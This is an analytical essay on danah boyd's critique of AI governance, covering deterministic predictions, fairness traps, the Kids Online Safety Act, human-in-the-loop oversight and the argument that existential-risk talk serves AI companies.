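# danah boyd on AI governance and what regulation should target

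## Who danah boyd is and why she rejects confident predictions about AI

danah boyd, who writes her name in lower case, is an American scholar of technology and society. She became known for research on teenagers and social media, and since 2023 she has been a persistent critic of the way companies, governments and academics talk about artificial intelligence. AI policy goes wrong, in her view, when it accepts somebody's prediction of what the technology will do, asks companies to fix social problems through product design, or takes human extinction as its frame. She developed much of this with co-authors.

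According to the computing association ACM (2022), boyd founded Data & Society, a non-profit that researches new technologies and their governance, in 2013. She was also a Partner Researcher at Microsoft Research, so she wrote some of her criticism of the technology industry while working for one of its largest companies. In 2025 she joined Cornell University as a professor of communication.

Her latest book is about the US census, but it began with a question about AI. Systems like AI run on data, and boyd wanted to know what makes people accept data as legitimate. She was already advising the Commerce Department, which houses the Census Bureau, and she told Hendrix (2026), in *The 'Jenga Politics' Threatening the US Census*, that she had meant to leave and pursue the question elsewhere. The bureau's head pointed out that his agency had been working on it for 230 years, and let her attend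 any meeting she wanted. She spent four years there as an ethnographer. Her book, *Data Are Made, Not Found* (2026), came out in September 2026 and follows the civil servants who counted 331,449,281 residents in 2020, during a pandemic, while politicians cut into their budget and schedule and attacked their statistical methods. boyd calls this "Jenga politics", after the game in which players pull blocks out of a tower and pile them on top, because everyone removes some support from the institution and adds a demand.

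A dispute over the 2020 census shows why she thinks the lesson carries over. The bureau has a legal duty to keep answers confidential, and since 1990 it had quietly added small random errors (noise) to its main published data so that nobody could identify individuals. For 2020 it adopted a more rigorous method called differential privacy and explained it openly, and a fight followed. Many users of the data had believed that the census simply finds people and adds them up, and boyd told ACM that the bureau's openness broke that belief. In an August 2026 blog post, *1 month until new book!*, she says that the legitimacy of such data comes from the "social fabric that surrounds it", not from the data themselves, and that the same politics will affect AI.

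### Five traps

Scholars of technology call this view *sociotechnical* because it treats a technology and the people, institutions and incentives around it as one system. boyd's most technical statement of the idea is *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019), a paper written with four co-authors. In it, they criticize the young field they worked in, which tried to build fair machine-learning models by writing a mathematical definition of fairness into the software. They object that fairness belongs to a whole court system or hiring process, and that the software, as one component, cannot be fair by itself. The paper describes five traps that designers fall into when they forget this.

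Their running example is the risk score that many American courts use before trial. Software estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, and a judge then decides whether to release the person, set bail or order detention. Suppose, for illustration, that the software recommends release for 70 of every 100 defendants in each of two racial groups, so its recommendations show no disparity. The judge follows every recommendation for the first group but detains one in five of the people recommended for release in the second. That means 70 people are released from the first group and only 56 from the second. The software works as designed, but its guarantee of equal treatment doesn't hold for the judge's decisions. This is the *framing trap*, in which the designers model the score but leave out the judge.

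A designer falls into the *portability trap* by moving a tool to a setting where the assumptions behind it no longer hold, such as from hiring to bail, or even from one county's courts to another's.

In the *formalism trap*, a designer treats a formula as the full meaning of a disputed idea. The best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed by race, and its makers replied that it was equally accurate across groups. Each side was using a different definition of fairness, and when definitions conflict irreconcilably, there is no mathematical way to choose between them. Selbst and colleagues think the choice depends on the setting. An employer screening résumés can let through some weak candidates because interviews will weed them out, but a court that wrongly labels someone dangerous keeps that person locked up.

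The *ripple effect trap* concerns how a tool changes the system around it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion. Defendants may lie on the questionnaire once they know what it is for. At sentencing, a dangerousness score may lead judges to give less weight to aims that nobody has quantified, such as rehabilitation.

The last trap is the *solutionism trap*, the failure to consider that the best answer may involve no new technology. Solutionism more generally is the belief that a technical design can permanently solve a social problem. A county that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release most defendants charged with nonviolent crimes without using a score. Selbst and colleagues therefore tell designers to consider the traps in reverse order, starting with whether to build anything.

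This is good advice, and the paper is less hostile to technology than a summary makes it sound. It accepts that a risk score may sometimes be the best option, and it calls for pilot studies of how judges respond before a full launch. It is less convincing when it says that approximations are as likely to make things worse as better where designers lack information about the setting, because it offers no evidence for those odds. The paper acknowledges that unaided judges are biased too, so the useful comparison is between the court with the tool and the court without it.

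Other researchers soon used the list outside fairness research. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applies it to several branches of AI research, including AI safety, which it criticizes for considering ripple effects only in a narrowly formal way.

### The case against "if x, then y"

ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and boyd, returning from a three-month sabbatical, found people predicting utopia and collapse with equal confidence. She answered with a blog post, *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* (2023). (One widely available copy carries a date of January 2024, but the software developer Simon Willison (2023) was already quoting the post on April 7, 2023.)

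Determinism, as boyd defines it, is reasoning that if x happens, y must follow. When x is a technology, scholars call it technological determinism. "Social media will connect the world" and "social media will destroy democracy" are both deterministic claims, and boyd's main criticism is that AI enthusiasts and critics both reason this way. She attributes this partly to incentives. Venture capitalists want certainty in a sales pitch, and she says the National Science Foundation does too. Critics find that certainty pleases funders and makes for good opinion pieces. The optimists usually have more money and power than the critics.

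She still thinks some futures are more likely than others, so she asks instead how a new technology shifts the probabilities, given the people and institutions already in place. A bridge between two cities makes some futures more likely and others less likely, while a bridge to nowhere changes little. Laws also shift probabilities, often in ways that surprise the politicians who passed them.

The distinction can be written in symbols, though boyd does not do so. A determinist says that the probability of y given x is 1. boyd wants to compare P(y | x, c) with P(y | not x, c) for many different outcomes y, where c is the context. The difference between the two probabilities may be large in one context and close to zero in another. A claim about what AI "will do to jobs" leaves out the context.

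boyd has some sympathy for people who talk as if they knew the future. She borrows a term from Lisa Messeri and Janet Vertesi, who studied scientists and engineers at NASA. A *projectory* is a path that a team projects from its present work into the future and then treats as a plan. Space missions take a long time and their funding is uncertain, and a shared projectory holds the group together. Some of it is delusion, boyd says, and a good deal of creativity comes from delusion.

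But budgets and political pressure limit NASA's projectories. Those of the AI companies faced fewer checks in 2023, and most people could check them only through the companies' reputations. So opponents, many of them AI researchers themselves, wrote dark projectories to compete with the bright ones. These stories, boyd argues, win influence for their tellers, including those who want to position themselves as brokers between the present and the future. On the podcast AI for All Tomorrows, recorded in June 2025, she described the message as "I know the future and therefore you should believe in me." She also compared AI to early bicycles, which came in many shapes before makers and riders settled on one. Talk of an inevitable AI future, she argued, is an attempt to end the equivalent period for AI early, on terms that suit the largest companies.

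Her proposal is fairly modest. She wants protocols for assessing new AI models and ways to check, industry by industry, whether the disruptions pundits predict are happening. The results would feed back into development, much as a doctor treats a patient, watches the response and adjusts the treatment. She asks why almost nobody has built the means to see whether AI is upending an industry when so many people expect it to.

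### Fellow academics

boyd's later remarks suggest that her objection to confident predictions about AI applies to fellow scholars as well as to Silicon Valley. In November 2024 she gave a talk at the Edinburgh Futures Institute titled "Here be dragons", the phrase associated with unexplored areas on old maps. In an interview afterwards, boyd and Doyuran (2025), *A Sociology of Dragons*, she said that many of her peers, some of them dear friends, had taken up as much "deterministic and inevitability logic" as she had seen in the technology industry for decades. A scholar who announces that AI will wreck the university has accepted the industry's premise that AI's effects are settled, and differs only in expecting them to be bad. boyd wants colleagues to be critical without that premise, and to look at the political and economic arrangements behind the systems. *We Need an Interventionist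 Mindset*, her essay for Tech Policy Press, extends the criticism to journalists, companies and policymakers, who she says reinforced the technologists' predictions when they could have challenged them.

### Forecasts with numbers

boyd objects to certainty about AI but accepts probabilistic forecasts in principle. "We can make bets about the probabilities of certain futures," she told ACM in 2022, before adding that nobody can see the future. Her argument therefore does not rule out a forecast that AI has a 30 percent chance of replacing most paralegals by 2032. Unlike a claim of the form "if x, then y", that forecast leaves a 70 percent chance of something else.

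Her own proposal needs forecasts. People can check whether a predicted disruption is unfolding only if the forecaster states what will happen and by when, and probabilities let them score the forecaster over many predictions. boyd's own expectations are harder to score. She said on the podcast that current political and economic arrangements make a "really toxic" future far easier to reach than a joyful one. That is a sensible claim about probabilities, but it has no number or date. According to the introduction to the Edinburgh interview, she was right on nearly every point about technology under the second Trump administration. Because she attached no odds to those points, a reader cannot tell how much foresight that took.

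Two parts of her argument still apply to forecasts stated as numbers. First, a single figure can leave out context. The 30 percent figure for paralegals doesn't show how it would change with a new licensing rule or a rise in the price of AI, both of which a government can influence. Conditional forecasts, which give separate odds for each policy, come closer to what she wants. Second, a number can carry as much unearned authority as a prophecy, particularly when the person quoting it has something to sell. That is a reason to ask who is making the forecast and why, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

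The point matters most for what policymakers call *frontier risk*, the severe or catastrophic harm, including human extinction, expected from the most capable AI systems. The idea moved from a small research community into mainstream politics during 2023. In March, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. In May, researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In November, at a British government summit at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning of possible catastrophic harm from "frontier AI".

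Some of boyd's circle saw the industry's predictions about AI as an old habit. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* (2023), Jenna Burrell, then director of research at Data & Society, drew on a 2010 book by Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell about technologists' fixation on a future "just around the corner". Dourish and Bell had argued that this fixation distracts from the present and lets technologists avoid responsibility for it.

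boyd's argument against determinism applies to anyone who says that advanced AI will certainly kill everyone, and equally to anyone who says that it certainly won't. It gives no reason to dismiss a person who puts the chance at 5 percent and thinks 5 percent is far too high. boyd herself wrote in the 2023 post that "both the best case and worst case scenarios could happen." Her preferred remedy, watching the effects as they unfold and correcting course, also works least well for a harm that nobody could reverse. The Bletchley summit did bring a little of the evaluation she had asked for, since Britain used it to launch a public institute for testing advanced models. Tests of that kind measure what a model can do. They don't track what happens to a law firm or a school after it arrives, which was the other half of her request.

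## Why boyd distrusts design mandates and human oversight as fixes

boyd first turned her argument against determinism on a piece of legislation in early 2024. The Kids Online Safety Act, or KOSA, is a US bill about social media, but her objections to it shaped her criticism of AI policy a year later. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced it in February 2022, after a former Facebook employee, Frances Haugen, leaked the company's research on Instagram and teenage girls. Angel and boyd (2024), in *Techno-legal Solutionism*, take the bill as their main example of the habit in their title. María Angel was then a doctoral candidate in law at the University of Washington. *Techno-legal solutionism* is their name for laws that require companies to solve social problems through product design.

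### The argument against the Kids Online Safety Act

Angel and boyd object specifically to the bill's *duty of care*, a legal duty to take reasonable measures to avoid harming others. The December 2023 text required platforms to take such measures in designing and running anything they knew minors used. These measures were meant to "prevent and mitigate" listed harms, including anxiety, depression, eating disorders, bullying, sexual exploitation, addiction-like use and the marketing of drugs or gambling.

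They find a chain of reasoning behind this: the way companies design platforms causes the harms on the list, so better design would make the harms go away, but companies have no incentive to do that work, so the law must force them.

Angel and boyd doubt the first claim in the case for design mandates, that social media causes harm to young people. A panel of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research on social media and adolescents. It found that use correlated with both good and bad outcomes, and it rejected the strong causal claims common in public debate. Children who have trouble online often already have trouble offline, such as abuse at home. In *KOSA isn't designed to help kids*, boyd (2024) pointed out that depression among young people had risen alongside not only social media but also the opioid epidemic, school shootings and student debt.

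This evidence doesn't show whether social media's effect is large or small, but lawmakers often act on dangers they can't yet measure. boyd accepts that the danger exists. In an October 2024 post, which Techdirt's *The Social Media Moral Panic Is All About Confusing Risks & Harms* quotes at length, she separates *harm*, which implies a cause and somebody to blame, from *risk*, which people learn to manage. She says social media can be risky for teenagers, as can school, friendship and the kitchen.

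Even if platforms contribute to the harms, Angel and boyd don't think companies could eliminate them through design. No feature can make classmates include a lonely child, or stop news of a natural disaster from causing anxiety. Schools have every incentive to end bullying, but they haven't managed to. The law would therefore make companies liable for outcomes that also depend on parents, advertisers, other users and the children themselves.

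Angel and boyd don't oppose all rules about design. They liken another part of KOSA to seatbelts. It tells platforms to limit autoplay for minors and restrict the sharing of their location, and anyone can open the app and check whether the company has complied. The duty of care names almost no specific features. Angel and boyd compare it to ordering carmakers to prevent every accident and ensure that nobody ever distracts the driver. They want policymakers to work out what a "digital seatbelt" might be and then mandate it.

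They also warn about politics, because somebody has to decide which designs are harmful. The 2023 text gave no agency the power to write binding rules on the duty. Until an advisory council made recommendations, the platforms and the attorneys general who might sue them would have to work out what the duty meant. Blackburn had said she wanted to protect minors from "the transgender". LGBTQ activists feared that an attorney general would sue companies over material for gay and transgender teenagers, or that companies would remove it to be safe.

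Angel and boyd point to disinformation as a precedent. After the 2016 election, companies, researchers and federal agencies tried to reduce it without agreeing on what it was. Opponents redefined the term to suit themselves and sued, and most cooperation between companies and the government ended.

Events have supported Angel and boyd's political worry about the bill. The sponsors responded to that worry in February 2024 by removing state attorneys general from enforcement of the duty and leaving it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Many LGBTQ groups then dropped their opposition, according to American Action Forum's *KOSA Updates Seek to Address Critics' Concerns*. But control of the FTC changed with the next president. In August 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, said that somebody could still turn the bill against LGBTQ youth, and that he was more concerned because "the Trump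 FTC" was targeting transgender children (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA*, 2026).

boyd says her job at Microsoft led people to call her a sellout for opposing KOSA. Microsoft endorsed the bill in January 2024, so she was at least not repeating her employer's position.

### How much "reasonable measures" asks for

The main objection to Angel and boyd's argument is that the bill requires only "reasonable measures", not a guarantee that no teenager will be depressed. As their own paper explains, American courts already hold manufacturers to reasonable care in design. Carmakers have that duty but aren't liable for every crash, so the comparison with a law against all accidents is unfair.

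A better version of their complaint is that nobody knows what would be reasonable here. American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A company should take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose switching off autoplay for minors would cost a platform $3 million a year, and a court valued each prevented case of serious depression at $500,000. If the change prevented ten cases, the benefit would be $5 million and the company ought to make it. If it prevented two, the benefit would be $1 million and the company could leave autoplay on. Crash tests and accident records provide such numbers for seatbelts, but researchers can't yet tell whether switching off autoplay would prevent ten cases of depression, two or none.

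Later drafts address part of this. The duty now requires "reasonable care", which the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, considers broader than the old wording and closer to ordinary negligence law. The bill before the U.S. Senate (2025) applies the duty to any "design feature", meaning a component that encourages minors to use a platform more often or for longer. It covers only harms that a reasonable person would have foreseen and would blame partly on the feature. A company could therefore defend itself by showing that its design did not contribute to the harm, but it would still have to guess in advance what a regulator or judge would accept.

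Supporters of design regulation reply that the alternative is to trust the companies. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues in *To Protect Kids Online, Don't Ban Them from Social Media, Regulate Design* that companies treat children's safety as an image problem and offer gestures, such as safety features left off by default. Angel and boyd predict that a duty of care would produce more such gestures.

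There is some evidence that laws can make companies change their products. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, reports that documented child-safety changes on major platforms have grown substantially since Britain's design code for children's services took effect in 2021. But a count of changes doesn't measure whether children are better off, which is the point in dispute.

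### KOSA in 2026, and the chatbot bills

The Senate passed an earlier version of KOSA by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House did not pass it. The bill's last recorded step came on August 5, 2026, when the Senate's commerce committee approved the current version by voice vote. It had 75 cosponsors by then, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* (2026). Hagen (2026) explains in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that senators still have to settle their differences with the House.

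The largest difference is the duty of care, which the House left out of its own package, passed on June 29 by 267 votes to 117 (EDUCAUSE Review, *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act*, 2026). The package would instead require platforms to maintain and enforce "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against four types of harm. This requirement falls between a seatbelt rule and a general duty, because a regulator can check whether the procedures exist and whether the company follows them. The package's social media section covers only services whose main purpose is sharing users' content (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so most chatbots would fall outside it.

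The Senate version still faces free-speech objections. Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, quotes David Inserra of the libertarian Cato Institute, who says the bill lets the government define protected speech as dangerous to minors. By November senators were looking to pass online safety legislation through the annual defense bill, but they had put a different measure into it. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reports that this measure would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse.

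Legislators have mostly chosen specific rules for chatbots. A California law of October 2025 requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Operators must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York has a similar law. In Congress, the CHATBOT Act, which the Senate committee approved on the same day as KOSA, would require parental consent for teenagers' accounts and protective settings by default. Another bill from that day, the Youth AI Privacy Act, would ban advertising to minors in chatbots and limit how long a chatbot can keep memories of a child's conversations.

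The CHATBOT Act does include a broader duty, which would require companies to make "reasonable efforts" to stop their chatbots from showing minors obscene material or encouraging suicidal thoughts. Angel and boyd's argument is weaker here than it was for social media. Much of what hurts a teenager on Instagram comes from other people, but a chatbot's replies come from the company's own system, which the company can test before release and change afterwards. The company still can't control why a teenager is in despair, but the bill doesn't require it to.

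### Can a specific rule be solutionist too?

State legislatures have moved faster than Congress. In *Nerd Harder*, Reid, Neill and Ringel (2025) sort state child-safety laws by the kind of solutionism they find in each. A draft of the article counted laws from 2022 to 2024 and found that 22 states had enacted privacy protections for children, 19 required age checks for adult content, 12 required them for social media, and six had design codes.

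Their typology has three patterns. In the "checklist fallacy", a legislature treats safety as controlling particular features. Florida's law, for instance, lists infinite scrolling, push notifications, autoplay, live-streaming and visible counts of likes or views. The "false promise of age verification" is the belief that keeping younger users out will prevent harm, as in Arkansas and Utah. California's design code for children illustrates the "design determinism myth", the assumption that design directly determines how users behave and feel.

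Angel and boyd had presented limits on autoplay as the sensible kind of rule, like seatbelts, but Reid and colleagues count a list that includes autoplay among the fallacies. Their reasons are practical. Features change faster than laws do, companies can achieve the same effect by other means, and endless scroll may waste one teenager's evening but keep another reading about astronomy. But if both a broad duty and a narrow rule are solutionist, the label no longer helps a legislator choose between them. It works better as a criticism of what people promise. The claim that limiting autoplay will reduce late-night use is modest and a state can check it, unlike the claim that it will end the youth mental health crisis.

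### Intervene, evaluate, revise

boyd offered an alternative in a talk on March 5, 2025, which Tech Policy Press published as *We Need an Interventionist Mindset*. Policymakers and technologists share a weakness for "solutions", she argued, and each group reinforces it in the other. She returned to her comparison with the doctor who treats, watches and adjusts, and called each such step an *intervention*. A doctor chooses it on the evidence and tries to limit the side effects, but can't promise a cure. Sometimes, boyd added, the best step is to improve the conditions for a later intervention.

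boyd doesn't work out what such a law would look like, but it isn't hard to sketch one. A state could ban autoplay for minors for three years and decide beforehand what to measure, such as hours of use after midnight and hospital visits for self-harm. Researchers would compare the trend with that in similar states without a ban, and the legislature would then renew, amend or drop the rule. Reid and colleagues describe the variety of state laws as a set of natural experiments, so part of the machinery already exists.

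Her model complicates the case against KOSA, because doctors work under a duty of care. The law requires them to do what a competent doctor would have done, not to cure every patient. That standard rises as medical knowledge improves, without a new statute each time. A broad duty on platforms could develop in the same way, whereas changing a list of banned features takes new legislation. By boyd's own test of revisability, the duty of care she dislikes in KOSA has an advantage over the seatbelt rules that she and Angel prefer.

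Unlike social media, medicine has a large body of trials and an organized profession that largely agrees on good practice, so a court can ask other cardiologists what a careful cardiologist does. Nobody yet has that kind of knowledge about recommendation feeds and teenage anxiety. This seems a good reason to pay for the research before relying on the duty, or at least while introducing it.

boyd would in any case spend more effort away from the product. She wants affordable mental health care that young people can reach without going through their parents, and "digital street outreach" by adults who look for struggling teenagers online. In the October 2024 post she was happy for someone to tax social media companies to pay for school programs that build empathy and resilience.

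### Humans in the loop

Her example from AI policy is the *human in the loop*, a person who supervises an automated system and can overrule it. This safeguard is popular, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. boyd argues that the person often has neither the power nor the practice to intervene, and is there to take the blame. She borrows the term *moral crumple zone* from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who set out the idea in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

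A March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how this can happen. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road. The software had not correctly identified her, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault, but so were the people who had designed her job, which was to watch a machine that rarely required her to intervene.

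boyd says that oversight works only when incentives, skills and structures fit together. Courts that use risk scores show what happens when they don't. A judge who releases a defendant against the software's advice will take the blame if that person commits a crime, while a judge who follows the advice can point to the score. Formally, both are free to decide.

boyd's main case is US Airways Flight 1549, which she presents as an exception to a grim rule. In January 2009 an Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. In her telling, air traffic controllers relied on their models and instructed the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, to glide to Teterboro airport in New Jersey and not to try the water. He broke protocol, trusted his own experience and landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people survived. The investigation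 then revealed that the controllers' models had left out new buildings in New Jersey.

The 2010 report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, differs from this account in several places. The controller first offered Sullenberger a return to LaGuardia. Sullenberger said that he couldn't do it and might end up in the Hudson, then asked about Teterboro himself. When the controller arranged a runway there, he answered, "We can't do it." The radio transcript contains no instruction to avoid the river. He also didn't need to break protocol, since federal rules give a captain the final say and let him depart from the rules in an emergency.

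The board also judged his decision on different evidence. Pilots who flew the emergency in a simulator reached a runway in 8 of 15 usable attempts, including one of two at Teterboro, but they turned for the airport at once. When the board added a 35-second delay for the time a real crew needs to understand what has happened, the only attempt, at LaGuardia, failed. The board concluded that the river had offered the best chance of survival, and avoiding buildings played no part in that conclusion.

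The report partly supports boyd's account of the computer's role. She repeats Sullenberger's complaint that software limits he couldn't override made the landing harder and caused needless injuries. The board agreed that the flight-control system had weakened his attempt to raise the nose in the last seconds, but it also found that the system had let him pull the stick all the way back without any danger of stalling. Flight 1549 is therefore a poor example of a man defying machines and a better one of what boyd asks for later in the same talk, an arrangement of people and technology that holds up when something breaks.

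She goes further, saying that aviation "is breaking down" because the industry has added automation for decades while putting more pressure on the humans. She was speaking five weeks after an army helicopter and a regional jet collided over Washington, killing 67 people. The accident rate had also risen the year before, from 1.87 per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024, according to the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency.

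Flying, however, became roughly 39 times safer during the decades in which automation spread through the cockpit. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline Safety*, estimate that about one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The recent period includes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which faulty software repeatedly forced the nose down and 346 people died. Better engines, weather forecasts and training account for some of the improvement, so the figures don't prove that automation made flying safe, but they do rule out the claim that it has made flying more dangerous than it used to be.

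boyd's narrower point about skill survives. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic when ice blocked its speed sensors. The crew misread the situation and stalled an aircraft that could still fly, and all 228 people on board died. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Her claim that pilots seldom land safely after the machine fails is harder to accept, because an uneventful takeover doesn't make the news or lead to a major investigation.

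Aviation is also one of the best examples of the method boyd recommends. The crew of Flight 1549 had a checklist for losing both engines, but the manufacturer had written it for a failure at cruising altitude, and the crew finished only about a third of it before they reached the water. The board recommended a new checklist for failures at low altitude.

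## The argument that talk of existential risk serves AI companies

boyd had already told the story of Flight 1549 in April 2023, in *Deskilling on the Job*, a blog post about what happens to people's skills when machines take over their routine work. She sorted predictions about AI and jobs into two camps. Camp Automation expected AI to eliminate most jobs, while Camp Augmentation, where she placed herself, expected jobs to change. Young lawyers, for example, learn the profession through dull work that software could take over. boyd asked where experienced lawyers would come from if nobody did that work.

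"I'm not worried about the coming dawn of the Terminator," boyd wrote near the end. She worried that people would use AI "to wage war on our own labor forces" in pursuit of efficiency. She was stating her priorities, and had granted only weeks earlier, in her post against determinism, that the worst case could happen. In that post she also described the people building AI as begging for regulation "from a seemingly sincere place".

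By June 2025 she was more suspicious. She said on the podcast AI for All Tomorrows that such requests came from a 19th-century playbook for shutting out competitors, and that people who wanted to understand AI should look at "the whole arrangement of actors", not just the technology and the CEOs. In April 2026 she and three co-authors argued that the debate about AI safety draws attention away from that arrangement.

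### The safety decoy

In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) distinguish AI systems from the *Project of AI*, their term for the economic and political effort behind those systems. They call a topic of debate a *decoy* if it seems to hold AI companies to account but draws attention away from their power. They compare decoys to a magician's misdirection, though they don't think anyone has to plan them. Well-meaning critics created some of the decoys.

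Their argument about safety starts with the word's several meanings. Some people call a system safe if it works reliably and harms nobody. Others emphasize fairness and accountability, and engineers often mean *alignment*, getting a system to pursue the aims and values that people intend.

According to Vertesi and colleagues, companies and their investors tie this loose word to human extinction. They present AI as heading towards *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most tasks, and then towards a "superintelligent" system that might destroy humanity. Vertesi and colleagues trace the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If the danger is so large and technical, those who build the systems look like the right people to manage it. A company can then present its next model as part of the effort to protect humanity.

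Meanwhile, fewer people ask how the company got its money and influence, or whom its products harm. The harms of a new technology usually fall harder on some groups than on others, though a risk to "humanity" sounds like one that everyone shares equally. The authors object that society has largely left reducing existential risk to the people who will suffer least from AI's other consequences.

The authors give Anthropic and OpenAI as examples, and say that companies use safety to stand out to investors. Most of Anthropic's leaders came from OpenAI, which they thought was neglecting existential risk. Early in 2026, Anthropic publicly resisted taking humans out of decisions about weapons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, assured the public that the US Department of War would follow his company's "safety principles".

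These cases show that companies compete over the word "safety" and stretch its meaning. They don't show that the safety work lacks substance, because a firm can profit from a reputation for safety and also deserve it. Vertesi and colleagues also say that talk of safety helps reduce public concern about the companies, but they don't measure that effect.

### The inevitability decoy

The argument about safety depends on another decoy described in the same paper. People have little reason to let companies manage the dangers of AGI unless they believe that AGI is coming. Vertesi and colleagues describe how executives sustain that belief by moving the expected date closer or further away while insisting that AGI will arrive. They compare this to religious movements, in which a promised future can keep followers together even if it doesn't arrive, partly because the promise is vague.

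Belief in an inevitable future also changes how people judge spending. A data center that would otherwise look like a reckless bet seems necessary, and local opposition seems like a delay. Companies and politicians also talk of a race with China, often comparing it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The authors point out that this comparison leaves out the scientists who later felt guilty and worked to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They are even wary of some efforts to consult the communities that AI will affect, because participants may end up helping to shape a future they never agreed to.

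This argument describes a company that calls AGI dangerous and unavoidable and then asks for money to build it. It is a poor description of people who want governments to stop AGI, since they must believe that governments can.

### The pause letter and its critics

A dispute in March 2023 had already raised many of these issues. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. The letter asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", as quoted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), and said that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders."

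The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, objected to the letter. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. But in remarks quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations and steered discussion towards imaginary digital minds. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a summary of their reply from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, attributes the present harms of AI to the "people and corporations deploying automated systems". The four wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

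In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI." The Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI, and Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched his own AI company that year.

Gebru and her co-authors wanted to move attention from imagined harms to present ones. Vertesi and colleagues go further in their 2026 paper, warning that even attention to biased algorithms and chatbot-assisted suicide, which they call reprehensible harms, can end up serving the Project of AI. This makes their theory hard to test. If a company's safety program, a campaign to halt the company and a study of its biased software can all be decoys, it isn't clear what evidence would show that one of them was not.

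The people who signed the pause letter also had more varied motives than its critics suggested. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Their worries included misinformation, job losses, environmental damage and the concentration of power. The sample is small and self-selected, but at least these signatories used a letter about losing control of AI to raise several of the issues it supposedly obscured.

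### Who gains from a warning, and who gives it

Even if Mitchell was right about who benefited, the warning could still be true. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5 percent chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. The reader also thinks a company would issue a warning 80 percent of the time whether or not the danger was real, because warnings make its product sound powerful. Of 1,000 possible worlds, 50 are dangerous, and the company warns in 40 of them. It also warns in 760 of the 950 safe ones. Of the 800 worlds with a warning, 40 are dangerous, which is still 5 percent. The warning gives the reader no reason to change the estimate, so the reader has to look at the arguments about the technology itself.

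Vertesi and colleagues mostly don't address those arguments. They cite Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology" and consider superintelligence a distraction from real problems. But they don't estimate how likely a catastrophe is or explain why the technical case for worry fails.

Many of the people who warn of existential risk don't work for AI companies. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, but so did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes. Hinton had left Google that month to speak freely. In a 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a worldwide halt to developing superintelligent AI. Soares was still warning of extinction in 2026, after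 most of the public had moved on, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel in 2026 called "The Existential Threat of AI", whose speakers included Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI. Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, treated the event as part of the senator's "descent into doomerism". But Sanders has spent decades attacking concentrated wealth, so it is hard to believe that talk of extinction has distracted him from corporate power.

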